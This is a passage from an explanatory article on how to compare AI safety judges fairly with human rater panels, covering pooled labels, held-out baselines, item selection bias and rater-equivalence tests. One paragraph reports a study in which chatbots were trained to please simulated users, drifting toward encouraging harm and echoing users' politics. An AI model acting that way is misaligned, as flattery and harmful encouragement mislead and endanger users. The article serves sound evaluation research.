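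The formula also shows how misleading an unequal comparison would have been here. Two DICES raters correlate with each other at only about 0.26. Against that figure, GPT-4's 0.59 would have looked more than twice as good as human performance, but even the median person's 0.51 would have looked almost twice as good. This inflation is the difference between √*c* and *c*, which is largest, at 0.25, when *c* is 0.25. The wrong comparison therefore does the most harm with safety ratings on which people disagree a lot.

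### Checking published comparisons

Readers can use the formula to check papers that report only the two unequal figures. A new person has their own quirks, so their expected correlation with the average of *k* others is the square-root expression above multiplied by √*c*.

*AnswerCarefully* (2025), a dataset for making Japanese language models safer, reports that GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.57–0.68 with the average of three people's ratings when GPT-4 had reference answers to consult. Pairs of people correlated at 0.56–0.70, so the paper describes GPT-4 as almost at the level of agreement between people and reliable enough to use. But given that level of agreement between pairs, a fourth person like them should correlate with the average of the three at about 0.67–0.78. By that standard GPT-4 was clearly worse than a typical rater, though it may still have been good enough for the paper's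 purposes.

Correcting the comparison does not always remove the judge's lead. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge picking the more persuasive of two arguments matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed only 56.0% of the time. In the simple model above, people who agree 56% of the time are each right about 67% of the time (0.67² + 0.33² ≈ 0.56). One of them would therefore match the majority of even a very large panel only about 67% of the time, and less often if some pairs of arguments were harder than others. Pooling could explain most of the 16-point gap, but the judge would still be about five points ahead.

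In *Chain of Risk*, Li and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging the agreement between each judge and each individual person, so no pooled label inflates the judges' figures. The judges' small lead over the human pairs therefore needs another explanation, such as one careless rater among the three.

### Raters are not interchangeable

The formula assumes that any two raters' scores correlate equally well and that each rater's quirks are unrelated to everyone else's. Real panels don't meet these assumptions, which can change the result.

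Some people are better raters than others. Movva and colleagues removed 11 of the original 123 raters for disagreeing with the majority more than 80% of the time. Several of the 11 had marked nearly all replies safe or nearly all unsafe. DICES had excluded 19. Stricter exclusions leave a stronger group of people for the judge to beat, so an auditor should check the exclusion rules before comparing percentiles across studies.

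*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) shows how much unequal skill among raters can matter. It used an archive of English learners' speech with about 80 trained raters per recording. Two raters' fluency scores correlated at 0.39 on average. From the panel's reliability, Uehara predicted that one rater would correlate with the consensus at 0.60, and measured 0.62, so the averaging formula works well there too. But the median rater's correlation was 0.73, which suggests that a minority of poor raters pulled the average down.

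The choice between those two figures affects how good the automated scorer seems. The scorer combined measures of pausing and speed with one language-model judgment, and its correlation with the consensus was 0.82. By the averaging formula, that matches the average of about 3.2 people if a typical person's correlation is 0.62, but only about 1.8 people if it is 0.73.

Quirks can also be shared, and then averaging preserves them. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, returned to the DICES raters and learned a small set of rules for each person that predicted which replies that person would call unsafe. They compared these rules with rules learned from the dataset's "gold-standard" labels and found three recurring differences:

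- Some people marked a reply unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to rate only the chatbot's final reply.
- Some did so when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- Some did so when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

Oesterling and colleagues call the first a misunderstanding of the task and the other two reasonable readings of an unclear policy. Their method could detect only reasons for calling a reply unsafe, so it would have missed people who had their own reasons for being lenient. Still, if many raters misread the instructions in the same way, the formula counts their misreading as part of what raters share. Recruiting a thousand more people like them would make the panel average steadier but would not remove the misreading.

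A reliable average can therefore be the wrong target. Narayanan compared experts with crowdworkers and found that each group produced a reliable average, but the two averages hardly correlated. Correcting for noise within each panel would not have revealed a problem with either average.

### Where GPT-4 and the panel disagreed

The two halves of the DICES panel correlated at 0.95, so chance differences between people cannot explain why GPT-4's correlation with the panel was only 0.59. Randomness in the model cannot explain it either, because when Movva and colleagues ran their models twice on conversations from a companion dataset, each model's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.94 or higher. GPT-4 and the panel must have been applying different standards, so the researchers read the conversations on which the two differed.

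GPT-4 rated 27 replies safe that most people had called unsafe. In 17 of these, the user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and the chatbot had given a harmless-sounding answer. GPT-4 also rated 21 replies unsafe that most people had called safe. In 15 of these, the chatbot had either made a biased statement, such as a flattering stereotype, or responded neutrally to a hateful remark.

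| What the user said | What the chatbot replied | People who called it unsafe | GPT-4's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked what to do about cheating on his wife | It would "always advocate open and honest communication" | 76.8% | 1 (safe) |
| Asked what to do for a cough | Recommended tea | 63.4% | 1 (safe) |
| Said that white people are the best race | "That's a bold statement." | 34.8% | 3 (unsafe) |
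| Asked for the best adjective for Asian women | Listed compliments, such as "hard-working" | 25.9% | 3 (unsafe) |

These disagreements do not show which side was right. On the reply about tea, the people were right if the operator forbids its chatbot to give medical advice, but GPT-4 was right if "unsafe" means likely to hurt someone. Oesterling and colleagues found that college-educated raters had labelled that reply unsafe, while raters with a high-school education or less had labelled it safe. So the panel average depends partly on how many people from each group the researchers recruited.

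GPT-4's correlation of 0.59 and a person's 0.51 are similar but have different causes. A person's score is limited largely by quirks that would disappear in a group, while GPT-4's is limited largely by standards that it applies every time.

### Pooling people or pooling models

If averaging produces the extra agreement, pooling the AI judges should produce it too. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this on classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per study. The three researchers, all PhD students, labelled every text independently, and so did 13 language models using the same instructions. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

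Replacing the individual people with their majority vote raised agreement between models and people by 0.08 on average, and replacing the individual models with their majority vote instead raised it by 0.07. The gain came from the pooling itself, so a researcher who pooled only the people could have mistaken it for a strength of the models.

Nakamura and colleagues add that higher agreement does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, since a majority vote can override a defensible minority reading. In their main analysis, they therefore compare each model with individual people, and find that most models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other.

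Averaging 13 models helped slightly less than averaging three people. One likely reason is that models share more of their mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. At that level, ten judges provide about as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or 3.5, independent ones. Errors overlapped more among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. On a smaller scale, the ad-placement study also found that adding people to a group improved its predictions substantially, while averaging several AI judges helped only a little.

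Pooling also doesn't remove errors that raters make in the same direction. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges assessed whether 50 medical answers expressed enough uncertainty. Compared with the stricter clinician, GPT-5.5 was too lenient on 16 answers and too strict on one. The other three judges were also too lenient more often than too strict, by 16 to 3, 12 to 3 and 10 to 4. Using the stricter clinician as the reference exaggerates the imbalance, but the paper reports that the judges were generally more permissive than the clinicians. Combining the four judges' votes did not make the assessments more valid, and counting two-two ties as passes can only have added to the leniency.

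### Is the lack of individual noise an advantage?

A defender of AI judges could accept all of this and argue that it counts in the judge's favour. On this view, people's ratings are noisy and a judge's are not, so a judge that matches the consensus better than a person does is a better rater than that person, whatever the reason. The ad-placement study similarly suggests that models may learn people's combined preferences in training, while each individual's ratings contain personal variation.

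The reply is correct about a single reviewer. If a company sends each conversation to one person, the outcome depends on who gets it. In one DICES conversation, the chatbot responded to a remark about the Holocaust by asking what the Holocaust was, and 45.5% of the people called this unsafe. A reviewer chosen at random from that group would have a nearly even chance of flagging it, while a judge will usually give the same answer each time. Consistent errors are also easier to find and correct. By reading 27 conversations, Movva and colleagues found that GPT-4 was lenient about advice, and they suggest that a revised prompt might reduce such disagreements.

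But GPT-4's ratings also had individual variation. Their correlation of 0.59 with the panel average means that the average accounts for about 35% of their variation (0.59²). If repeated runs correlate at 0.94, only about 6% is randomness between runs, and the remaining 59% or so is specific to GPT-4 and stays the same from run to run. Averaging any number of runs would therefore raise GPT-4's correlation only from 0.59 to about 0.61, whereas averaging in a second person's ratings raises the median person's from 0.51 to about 0.64.

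A consistent judge can also do worse than one reviewer on a particular kind of case. Suppose the company's rules forbid relationship advice, and its chatbot often gives replies like the one to the unfaithful husband. If individual reviewers behaved like the DICES raters, they would catch about three in four of these replies, while GPT-4 would miss them all.

Part of the judge's advantage over one person may also come from poor instructions. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the labelling guide for one of their tasks, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and agreement between the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several models improved to between 0.54 and 0.64. If people label inconsistently because their guide is vague, a company could improve single reviewers by clarifying the guide, without replacing them.

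How good a judge's score looks depends on which of two limits it is compared with. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) separates the score of a typical person, whose ratings contain individual noise, from the highest score that an ideal model without such noise could reach. Papers call both limits ceilings. In DICES, the lower limit is 0.51 and the upper one, by the averaging formula, is about 0.99. Uehara reports similar limits, 0.60 and 0.99, and the "single-human ceiling" in that paper's title is the lower one. A judge that passes the lower limit outperforms one typical rater. GPT-4's score of 0.59 is much closer to that limit than to the upper one.

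A company that has one person review each conversation could cite GPT-4's result as a reason to consider switching to it, if the company wants the panel's view of what is unsafe. A company that averages three people's ratings could not, because its current process would score 0.72.

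## Score people and the judge in the same way, on items chosen fairly

GPT-4's result on the DICES conversations came with a fair human score for comparison. Most judges' results don't, so an auditor has to calculate one from the individual ratings. In November 2026, He and colleagues did this for three published sets of ratings from software engineering. People had rated summaries of code, commit messages (the messages programmers write to describe a change), and the readability of code.

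| Task | Items | People per item | Judge the original study found best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries | 1,163 | 3 | GPT-4-turbo |
| Commit messages | 400 | 6 | GPT-4 |
| Code readability | 124 | 9 | Mistral Large |

None of these is a safety task, and the size of the gaps may well differ for harmful text. But the method uses only individual ratings, which a safety team can also collect.

### Hold out one person at a time

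The procedure has five steps:

1. Remove one rater from the panel and take the median of the others' ratings for each item.
2. Pair the removed rater's ratings with those medians.
3. Repeat for every rater, and compute one agreement score from all the pairs. This is the matched human baseline.
4. Compute the judge's agreement with the median of the whole panel.
5. Subtract the judge's score from the baseline.

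He and colleagues measure agreement with a version of Krippendorff's alpha that treats a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. They call the result of step 5 the matched gap, and they compare it with the "raw gap" that papers usually rely on:

- raw gap = agreement between raters − judge's agreement with the panel label
- matched gap = matched human baseline − judge's agreement with the panel label

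A negative gap favours the judge. On code readability, Mistral Large's agreement with the panel label was 0.28 and the raters' agreement with each other was 0.23, so the raw gap was −0.05 and the judge seemed to beat people. The matched human baseline was 0.40, so the matched gap was +0.12, which was not statistically significant with only 124 pieces of code. Mistral Large had not beaten people, but the data do not establish that it was worse.

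The difference between the two gaps is 0.23 − 0.40 = −0.17. This is the part due to aggregation, the extra agreement that comes from pooling. The judge's score cancels out, so the usual comparison would have favored any judge on this benchmark by 0.17.

The judge still has a slight advantage because it is compared with the median of all nine raters, while each person is compared with the median of the other eight, which is slightly noisier. As a rough estimate from the averaging formula, if raters correlate with each other at 0.26, as in DICES, the larger panel raises the judge's expected correlation by about 1.5% when there are nine raters, but by about 12% when there are three. With three raters, each person is also compared with the median of only two ratings, which is noisy, so He and colleagues recommend at least four raters.

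An evaluator can remove the inequality by scoring the judge and the held-out person against the same remaining raters. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) did this for a safety judge in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained chatbots to please simulated users and had GPT-4.1-mini rate how far each reply encouraged harmful behaviour or echoed the user's politics. The researchers also rated 150 replies themselves, without seeing the judge's scores. Measured against the average of the other two researchers, a held-out researcher's alpha was 0.807 and the judge's was 0.786. The judge had a slightly higher Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, at 0.831 to the researcher's 0.822. The judge tended to rate harmful advice more leniently than the researchers did, so they use it to track changes during training, not to measure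 how harmful a model is.

### Newer models did not close the gap

Over all items, the original judges scored 0.03 to 0.30 below the matched human baseline on all nine comparisons (three qualities of code summaries in each of two programming languages, two qualities of commit messages, and readability). He and colleagues then tried Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and all three scored significantly below the baseline on every comparison. On readability they scored 0.17–0.19, lower than the much older Mistral Large.

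The newer models may have scored lower for reasons other than knowing less about readable code. The target was the median rating of nine computer science students, so a model could score lower for noticing something the students missed. Alpha is also lower for a judge that ranks everything as people do but is consistently a point harsher. And the newer models were given prompts written for earlier models. The results do show that greater general ability doesn't automatically make a model better at predicting a panel's ratings, which a company needs from a model that stands in for its raters.

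Two systems that combine several AI ratings did better on readability. CodeVisionary has several agents write separate reports and then negotiate a score, and SE-Jury merges the verdicts of several judging strategies. Both ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model. CodeVisionary scored 0.52 and SE-Jury 0.46, neither significantly different from the human baseline of 0.40. When He and colleagues removed the difference in panel size, CodeVisionary's lead over the held-out person grew to 0.16 and became statistically significant.

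That is the best result for AI judges in the study, and the matched comparison supports it. It may partly reflect pooling, since a combined AI score was compared with a single person's. It also did not carry over to other tasks. In judging how well commit messages explained the reason for a change, CodeVisionary scored 0.37 and SE-Jury scored −0.04, slightly worse than chance, against a human baseline of 0.78.

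### Choosing items by disagreement makes an outsider look good

Choosing the items on which people disagreed biases the comparison between people and the judge, even if the scoring is fair. Evaluators may choose these items because they often want to know how a judge does on hard cases.

Two raters from the earlier example, each independently right 80% of the time, agree on 680 of 1,000 replies and disagree on 320. A third, equally accurate person labels the same replies.

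| Replies | Number | The two people agree with each other | The third person agrees with one of them, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 68% | 68% |
| Those they disagreed on | 320 | 0% | 50% |
| Those they agreed on | 680 | 100% | 76.5% |

On the 320 contested replies, the third person's label has to match one of the two people's labels, as a coin flip would, so the third person seems to beat them by 50 points. On the other 680, the third person seems to be 23.5 points worse. Neither difference has anything to do with skill, because the two people's labels, but not the third person's, decided which group each reply went into.

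Elangovan, Xu and colleagues had already described the pattern on contested items in *Beyond correlation* (2024). One of their datasets, MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and has labels from five people per item. Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement with the majority label was 0.72, compared with 0.70 among the people. On the 16% of items with the most disagreement, the judge scored 0.37 and the people 0.04. On the 58% where all five people agreed, the judge scored 0.83 and the people 1.00. Using simulated labels, they showed that even a random labeller can appear to beat people when enough items are contested. They recommended reporting results separately by level of human agreement.

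They also argued that a judge that truly approximated the human majority would score close to 1.00 on the unanimous items. That standard is too strict, because the 1.00 comes from selecting items on which those five people happened to agree, and a sixth person would sometimes have dissented. He and colleagues checked this on commit messages by selecting those on which five raters agreed and then scoring the sixth. Human agreement fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for how well a message described the change, and to 0.76 for how well it explained the reason. GPT-4 still scored significantly lower on both, so selection explains only part of the judges' apparent weakness on clear items. The remaining weakness is worrying for safety work, because a judge that errs where people readily agree is missing cases that a human reviewer would probably catch.

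### Two ways to check for the effect

He and colleagues propose two controls. One puts a person in the judge's role. The remaining raters decide which items are contested and supply the labels, and the person is scored exactly as a judge would be. If the person also "beats people", the selection of items is enough to produce such a lead.

This happened with the code summaries. On those where all three raters gave different scores for content adequacy (whether the summary covers what matters), GPT-4-turbo led the matched baseline by 0.43 in both Java and Python, which looked superhuman. When one of the raters took its place, on summaries where the other two disagreed, that person led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. On the same summaries and against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 in Java and 0.30 in Python, less than the person did.

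The other control splits the six raters of each commit message into two groups of three. One group decides which messages are contested, and the other provides the labels and the human baseline. He and colleagues averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing the first group. The table shows GPT-4's lead on the 200 messages whose explanations of a change divided the raters most, and what happened to that lead under each check.

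| How people and GPT-4 were compared | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|
| Raters with each other, GPT-4 with the panel label (raw) | 0.24 |
| Held-out person and GPT-4 each with a panel label (matched) | 0.06 |
| The same, with separate raters choosing the messages | 0.03 |
| Both with the same five raters, who also choose the messages | −0.04 |
| Both with individual raters, one at a time | 0.07 |

The raw lead was significant, but the matched lead of 0.06 and the deficit of 0.04 were not. The last row is more favourable to GPT-4, whose lead of 0.07 is significant. Pooling cannot explain this lead because the comparison uses no pooled labels, but selection could. Disagreements among all six raters determined which messages counted as contested, and that lowers the raters' agreement with each other more than their agreement with GPT-4. Over all 400 messages, people led by 0.04 on this measure.

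In their study of political texts, Nakamura and colleagues also used different coders for sorting the items and scoring the models. Two of the three coders sorted the texts into clear and ambiguous, and each model was scored on its agreement with the third. On the tasks with better human agreement, the models matched the third coder on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. Because the third coder had no part in the sorting, that drop is evidence that models struggle with texts that divide people. It doesn't show whether models handle ambiguous texts better than people do. Testing that would require a fourth coder, whose agreement with the third could be compared with the models' agreement.

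He and colleagues also offer a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, which weights each item by how far people's agreement on it exceeds random scoring, so contested items count less. A score of 0 is what a scorer would get by drawing ratings at random in the proportions people use, and 1 is the level of agreement among the human raters. In their worked example, an item rated 5, 5, 5 has a weight of 2, one rated 4, 4, 3 has a weight of 0.67, and one rated 1, 3, 5 has a weight of 0. A judge that rates each of the first two items 4 scores 0.60.

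This score avoids rewarding a judge for contested items, but it is biased in the opposite direction. It gives more weight to items on which these particular raters agreed, so a new person would also score below 1. In the example of 1,000 replies, if half are unsafe, the equally good third person would score only 0.53. GPT-4-turbo's 0.57 for the content adequacy of Java summaries is therefore hard to interpret until someone computes a held-out person's score in the same way.

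### Leaving out hard cases

Medical researchers have long known a related problem as spectrum bias. A study that compares very sick patients with very healthy people leaves out those whose condition is hardest to diagnose, and the FDA warns that this makes a test look better than it will be in use. Such studies are common. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe*, a review of blood tests, rated all 57 studies that compared known patients with known non-patients at high risk of bias for this reason.

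Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, measured the effect directly. They used 856 blood samples from a random survey of a German county to check four main antibody tests against a laboratory measure of whether the blood could neutralise the coronavirus. They then recalculated the tests' sensitivity without the 241 samples that had borderline results on that measure.

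| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all samples | Sensitivity, borderline samples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% |
| The researchers' own | 89.2% | 98.2% |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% |

Every test scored higher on the easy set, and the weakest improved the most. The YHLO test trailed Roche's spike test by 12 points on the full set but by less than 4 on the easy one, and the two Roche tests swapped ranks. An evaluator who compares AI judges only on clear cases could likewise miss a large difference between them or pick the wrong one.

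AI safety papers leave out hard cases too, usually for understandable reasons. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) checks automatic safety labels against five people's votes, but drops items on which most people chose "uncertain" or no label won. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of chatbots as counsellors, drops items that an expert judged neutral. If a policy doesn't settle a case, counting it as the judge's mistake would be unfair. The score on the remaining items is valid for clear cases. For this reason, some researchers prefer the term "spectrum effect", according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. The score becomes misleading when someone quotes it for everything the judge will see.

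*SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for designing software specifications, reports both kinds of figure. Two people checked 852 yes-or-no criteria and agreed on 763 of them, or 89.6%. The majority of nine AI judgments matched the two people 91% of the time on average over all 852 criteria, and 95.8% of the time on the 763. On the other 89, it necessarily matched one person and not the other. Comparing the 95.8% with the 89.6% would wrongly put the AI six points ahead, because the two people agreed on 100% of those 763 criteria. In the paper's own, fairer comparison, a single AI judgment matched a single person 89.9% of the time.

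The FDA advises reporting performance twice when some test results are unclear, counting the unclear results once as positive and once as negative. Evaluators could treat uncertain panel labels the same way. Suppose a judge matches the panel on 76 of 80 clear replies, and the panel is uncertain about another 20. The judge's agreement on the clear replies is 95%. If it flags 15 of the uncertain replies as unsafe, its agreement over all 100 is 91% when the uncertain replies count as unsafe and 81% when they count as safe. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, takes another sensible approach by reporting human agreement separately for 158 representative cases and 40 borderline ones.

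### Spotting these faults in a published table

| What the paper reports | What may be wrong | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Judge against a majority or median, people against each other | The panel label is easier to match | A held-out person's score against the other raters |
| A judge's lead only on items people disputed | The raters' disagreement chose the items | The same analysis with a person in the judge's role |
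| Human agreement of exactly 100% | The raters' agreement chose the items | Ratings of those items by new people |
| Fewer items scored than rated, or scores only "where a majority exists" | Hard cases are missing | The number left out, and results with them included |
| Items chosen by a model's scores or errors | The sample favours or penalises particular models | Results on a random sample |

*SHARD* (2026), which trains models to be safe and helpful, scores its judge only on items where at least two of three people agreed. Selecting items this way is a fault, but it mattered little for helpfulness, where it excluded just one item in 50. A bigger problem is that the paper reports the judge's 76% match with the majority next to a kappa of 0.48 between people. These are different measures against different targets, so we cannot tell from them whether the judge did better or worse than a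 person.

Selection by a model is easier to overlook because the results table may look normal. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected new human labels for prompts that a strong safety classifier had apparently got wrong. Training on the new labels worked better than training on the old ones, which suggests that some of the classifier's "errors" were mistakes in the original labels. A test built from such prompts would make that classifier look much worse than it is.

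Choosing items by the judge's own scores can help the judge instead. Li and colleagues balanced their texts across categories based on their judges' scores, and Eshuijs and colleagues picked replies that covered a wide range of their judge's scores. This spreads out the judge's ratings more than people's, which raises the judge's correlations with people slightly more than people's correlations with each other. If every pair of raters correlates at 0.7 before selection, and selection doubles the variance of the judge's scores, a simple linear model predicts a correlation of 0.81 between judge and person and 0.80 between two people. That difference could explain the judge's lead of 0.009 in the study by Eshuijs and colleagues, but probably not the leads of 0.04 to 0.06 in *Chain of Risk*.

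## Choose how many people the judge must beat

A held-out person's score is the one to beat if the judge would replace a single reviewer. But some companies take the majority vote of three reviewers, and others have two people review each item and call in a third when they disagree. The table shows how much this matters in the earlier example, where each person is right on 80% of replies and their mistakes are unrelated.

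| Human process | Ratings per reply | Right |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1 | 80.0% |
| Majority of three | 3 | 89.6% |
| Two reviewers, with an equally skilled third to settle disagreements | 2.32 | 89.6% |
| Two reviewers, with an expert who settles 95% of disagreements correctly | 2.32 | 94.4% |

The third process does as well as the second because a third vote matters only when the first two people disagree, which happens on 32% of replies. The process with an expert does about as well as a majority of five ordinary reviewers. A judge that is right about 85% of replies would do better than a single reviewer but worse than all the other processes.

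Disputed replies are often the hard ones, so a real expert may settle fewer of them correctly than the table assumes. An evaluator can check this by scoring both the final labels from the company's process and the judge's labels against labels from people who took no part in either.

### The average person and the best person

Suppose a model scores 70 on an exam, and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the people's average of 60 but loses to two of the three. Calderon and colleagues use this example to argue for counting how many people a model beats. They add that an average can give too much weight to whoever labelled the most items.

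If a company could give the work to its best reviewers, the judge has to beat them. The company should identify those reviewers on one set of items and compare them with the judge on another, because the top score in any group is partly luck. If 20 equally good reviewers, each right 80% of the time, label 100 replies each, the top scorer will typically get about 87 right. We should expect that person to get 80 of the next 100 right. A judge that gets 84 right both times would lose to the top scorer on the first set and probably win on the second.

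### How many people is the judge worth?

Rater equivalence is the number of human raters whose combined judgment scores as well as the judge. GPT-4's rater equivalence of about 1.5 on the DICES conversations came from the averaging formula, which assumes that raters are interchangeable and their quirks unrelated. Resnick and colleagues instead estimate the number by forming panels from the ratings themselves:

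1. For each item, randomly pick some people for a scoring panel and some others for a competing panel. The scoring panel can be a single person.
2. Combine the competing panel's ratings into one answer per item, for example by majority vote.
3. Score those answers and the judge's answers against the scoring panel.
4. Repeat with other random picks, and average the scores.
5. Do all this for competing panels of one person, two people, three people and so on. The graph of average score against panel size is the power curve.
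6. Find the panel size at which the curve reaches the judge's score.

In one illustration, a classifier scores better than one rater and slightly worse than two. Its rater equivalence is 1.96, so a company could match it by having two people rate 96% of the items and one person rate the rest.

The two panels can come from different groups. Resnick and colleagues mention studies of misinformation in which panels of crowdworkers competed with panels of journalists and fact-checkers, and expert panels scored them. A safety team could similarly have its contract reviewers compete with the judge and let its policy specialists do the scoring.

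We can calculate a power curve from the earlier example, in which each person is right 80% of the time. If the competing panel votes and one other person scores it, a panel of one matches the scorer on 68.0% of replies, a panel of three on 73.8%, five on 76.5% and nine on 78.8%, and no panel gets above 80%.

A judge that is right about 90% of replies would score 74.0%, so it is worth about three people. But the curve flattens quickly, so a small error in the judge's score becomes a large error in the number of people. With 1,000 replies and one scoring person per reply, chance could easily move the judge's score by 2.7 points in either direction, making the judge seem worth fewer than three people or more than five. Estimates from few items also tend to be too high, as Resnick and colleagues point out. The curve is flatter at higher scores, so overestimating the judge's score adds more people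 than underestimating it by the same amount removes.

### A poor way of combining ratings flatters the judge

If the competing panel's ratings are combined badly, the panel scores lower than it should, and it takes more people to match the judge. For example, Resnick and colleagues tested how well Reddit users' up and down votes on posts predict which of two images people prefer. They scored the predicted probabilities using cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

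They combined the competing panel's choices in two ways. The simple way used the share of the panel that chose an image as the probability that the next person would choose it. With a panel of one, this share is always 0% or 100%, which is far too confident, because the next person may well disagree. With this method, it took 11.41 people to match Reddit's votes.

The better method was to find other items where a panel had split the same way and count how often the next person chose each option. If two votes for "unsafe" and one for "safe" were followed by another "unsafe" 90% of the time, the panel's answer would be a 90% chance of "unsafe". Resnick and colleagues call this the Anonymous Bayesian Combiner, and they prove that with enough data no other way of combining anonymous ratings gets a better cross-entropy score. With this method, 2.39 people were enough to match Reddit's votes.

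An auditor who sees a high rater equivalence should therefore check how the study combined people's ratings. The result can also depend on how well the judge's probabilities are calibrated. In another case study, Resnick and colleagues examined a classifier from Jigsaw, a Google company, that predicts whether people will see a Wikipedia comment as a personal attack. They used a random sample of 2,000 comments from a dataset of 23,179, each rated by 10 to 20 people. The classifier's rater equivalence was 4.24 with its original probabilities and 7.63 after they adjusted the probabilities to match how often people saw an attack.

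The original study found that the classifier beat groups of three people but lost to groups of five. It scored both the classifier and the groups against the majority vote of ten people, and its sample included extra comments from users Wikipedia had blocked. Resnick and colleagues scored against one person at a time. The confidence interval around 7.63 is also wide, because the classifier's score is on a flat part of the curve. It is safer to say the classifier was worth several people than seven or eight.

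The power curves cover only panels whose members work independently. A company whose reviewers discuss cases or use an adjudicator has to score that process separately and plot the result on the same graph.

### Can the judge take one annotator's place?

A company may only want to know whether it can use a judge instead of hiring another annotator. Calderon and colleagues designed their procedure of leaving out one annotator at a time, the Alternative Annotator Test, for this. Suppose the evaluator leaves out Ann. For categories, whoever matches more of the other people's labels on an item is closer to them. Two shares summarise how she and the judge compare:

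- *a* = share of items on which the judge is at least as close to the others as Ann is
- *b* = share of items on which Ann is at least as close to the others as the judge is

Ties count towards both. The judge beats Ann if a paired t-test shows that

*a* > *b* − ε,

where ε (epsilon) is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained but not experts, and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers. The evaluator repeats the test for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests, and works out the winning rate:

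winning rate = annotators the judge beats / all annotators.

The pass mark is 0.5. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators, because with only two there is no consensus to compare against. They found that 50 to 100 items were usually enough with an ε of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with an ε of 0.1.

The allowance can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 items, the judge and Ann tie on 70, the judge is closer on 12, and Ann is closer on 18. Then *a* is 0.82 and *b* is 0.88. If Ann is an expert, *a* has to be significantly above 0.68, and it is (p = 0.006), so the judge "beats" Ann even though she was closer to the others more often. If Ann is a crowdworker, *a* has to be significantly above 0.78, and it isn't (p = 0.23).

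Calderon and colleagues report that four of their models failed on every dataset except one of restaurant ratings when ε was below 0.05. When ε was above 0.3, nearly all of them passed on nearly every dataset. So their finding that some model passed on nine of ten datasets means that a model was good enough given its price. To test whether a model outperforms people, they set ε to zero and use true labels.

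The results also varied within datasets. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models passed at rating colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. When they rated chatbot replies to queer teenagers, all the models did well on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine questions. A safety team should therefore run the test separately for each kind of harm.

### A judge that passes everything can pass the test

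Rare labels are a serious problem for this test. In a dataset of rated summaries, 89% of the majority ratings for factual consistency were 5 out of 5. A small model from Mistral also gave mostly 5s, so it tied with people on most items and passed, although its ratings hardly correlated with theirs.

The same thing could happen with a safety judge. Suppose three people all call the same 95 replies safe and the other 5 unsafe, and a judge calls all 100 safe. For each person, *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 1. Even with the stricter allowance for crowdworkers, *a* only has to be significantly above 0.90, and it is (p = 0.012). The judge beats all three people and passes with a perfect winning rate, although it missed every unsafe reply.

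Calderon and colleagues propose correcting for this problem by weighting the items so that each label counts equally overall. The five unsafe replies would then make up half the total weight, *a* would drop to 0.5, and the judge would fail. Evaluators should use this correction whenever unsafe outputs are rare, and also report sensitivity.

### A newer version for scattered ratings

The original test needs the same annotators to rate many of the same items. In large projects, different people often rate different items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, propose a version for such data. For each item, they draw three human ratings at random, replace one with the judge's, and see how much agreement within the group changes. The judge passes if agreement clearly falls by no more than 10% of the disagreement among people:

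allowed fall = 0.1 × (1 − agreement among people).

They tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%), but trying several prompts on the same data gives a weak judge more chances to pass by luck. Results varied greatly by task. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness where people's agreement was 0.90.

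Omar and colleagues also checked whether passing the test indicates accuracy, using small photographs with known correct labels. People were right 94% of the time. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that passing indicates accuracy for photographs of cats and trucks, where people rarely make the same mistake. It is weaker evidence for safety ratings because, as the researchers acknowledge, the test cannot detect errors that the judge shares with people.

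Passing also means little when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. Human agreement on DICES is 0.20, right at that limit. The allowed fall there is 0.08, so a judge could lower agreement by more than a third and still pass.

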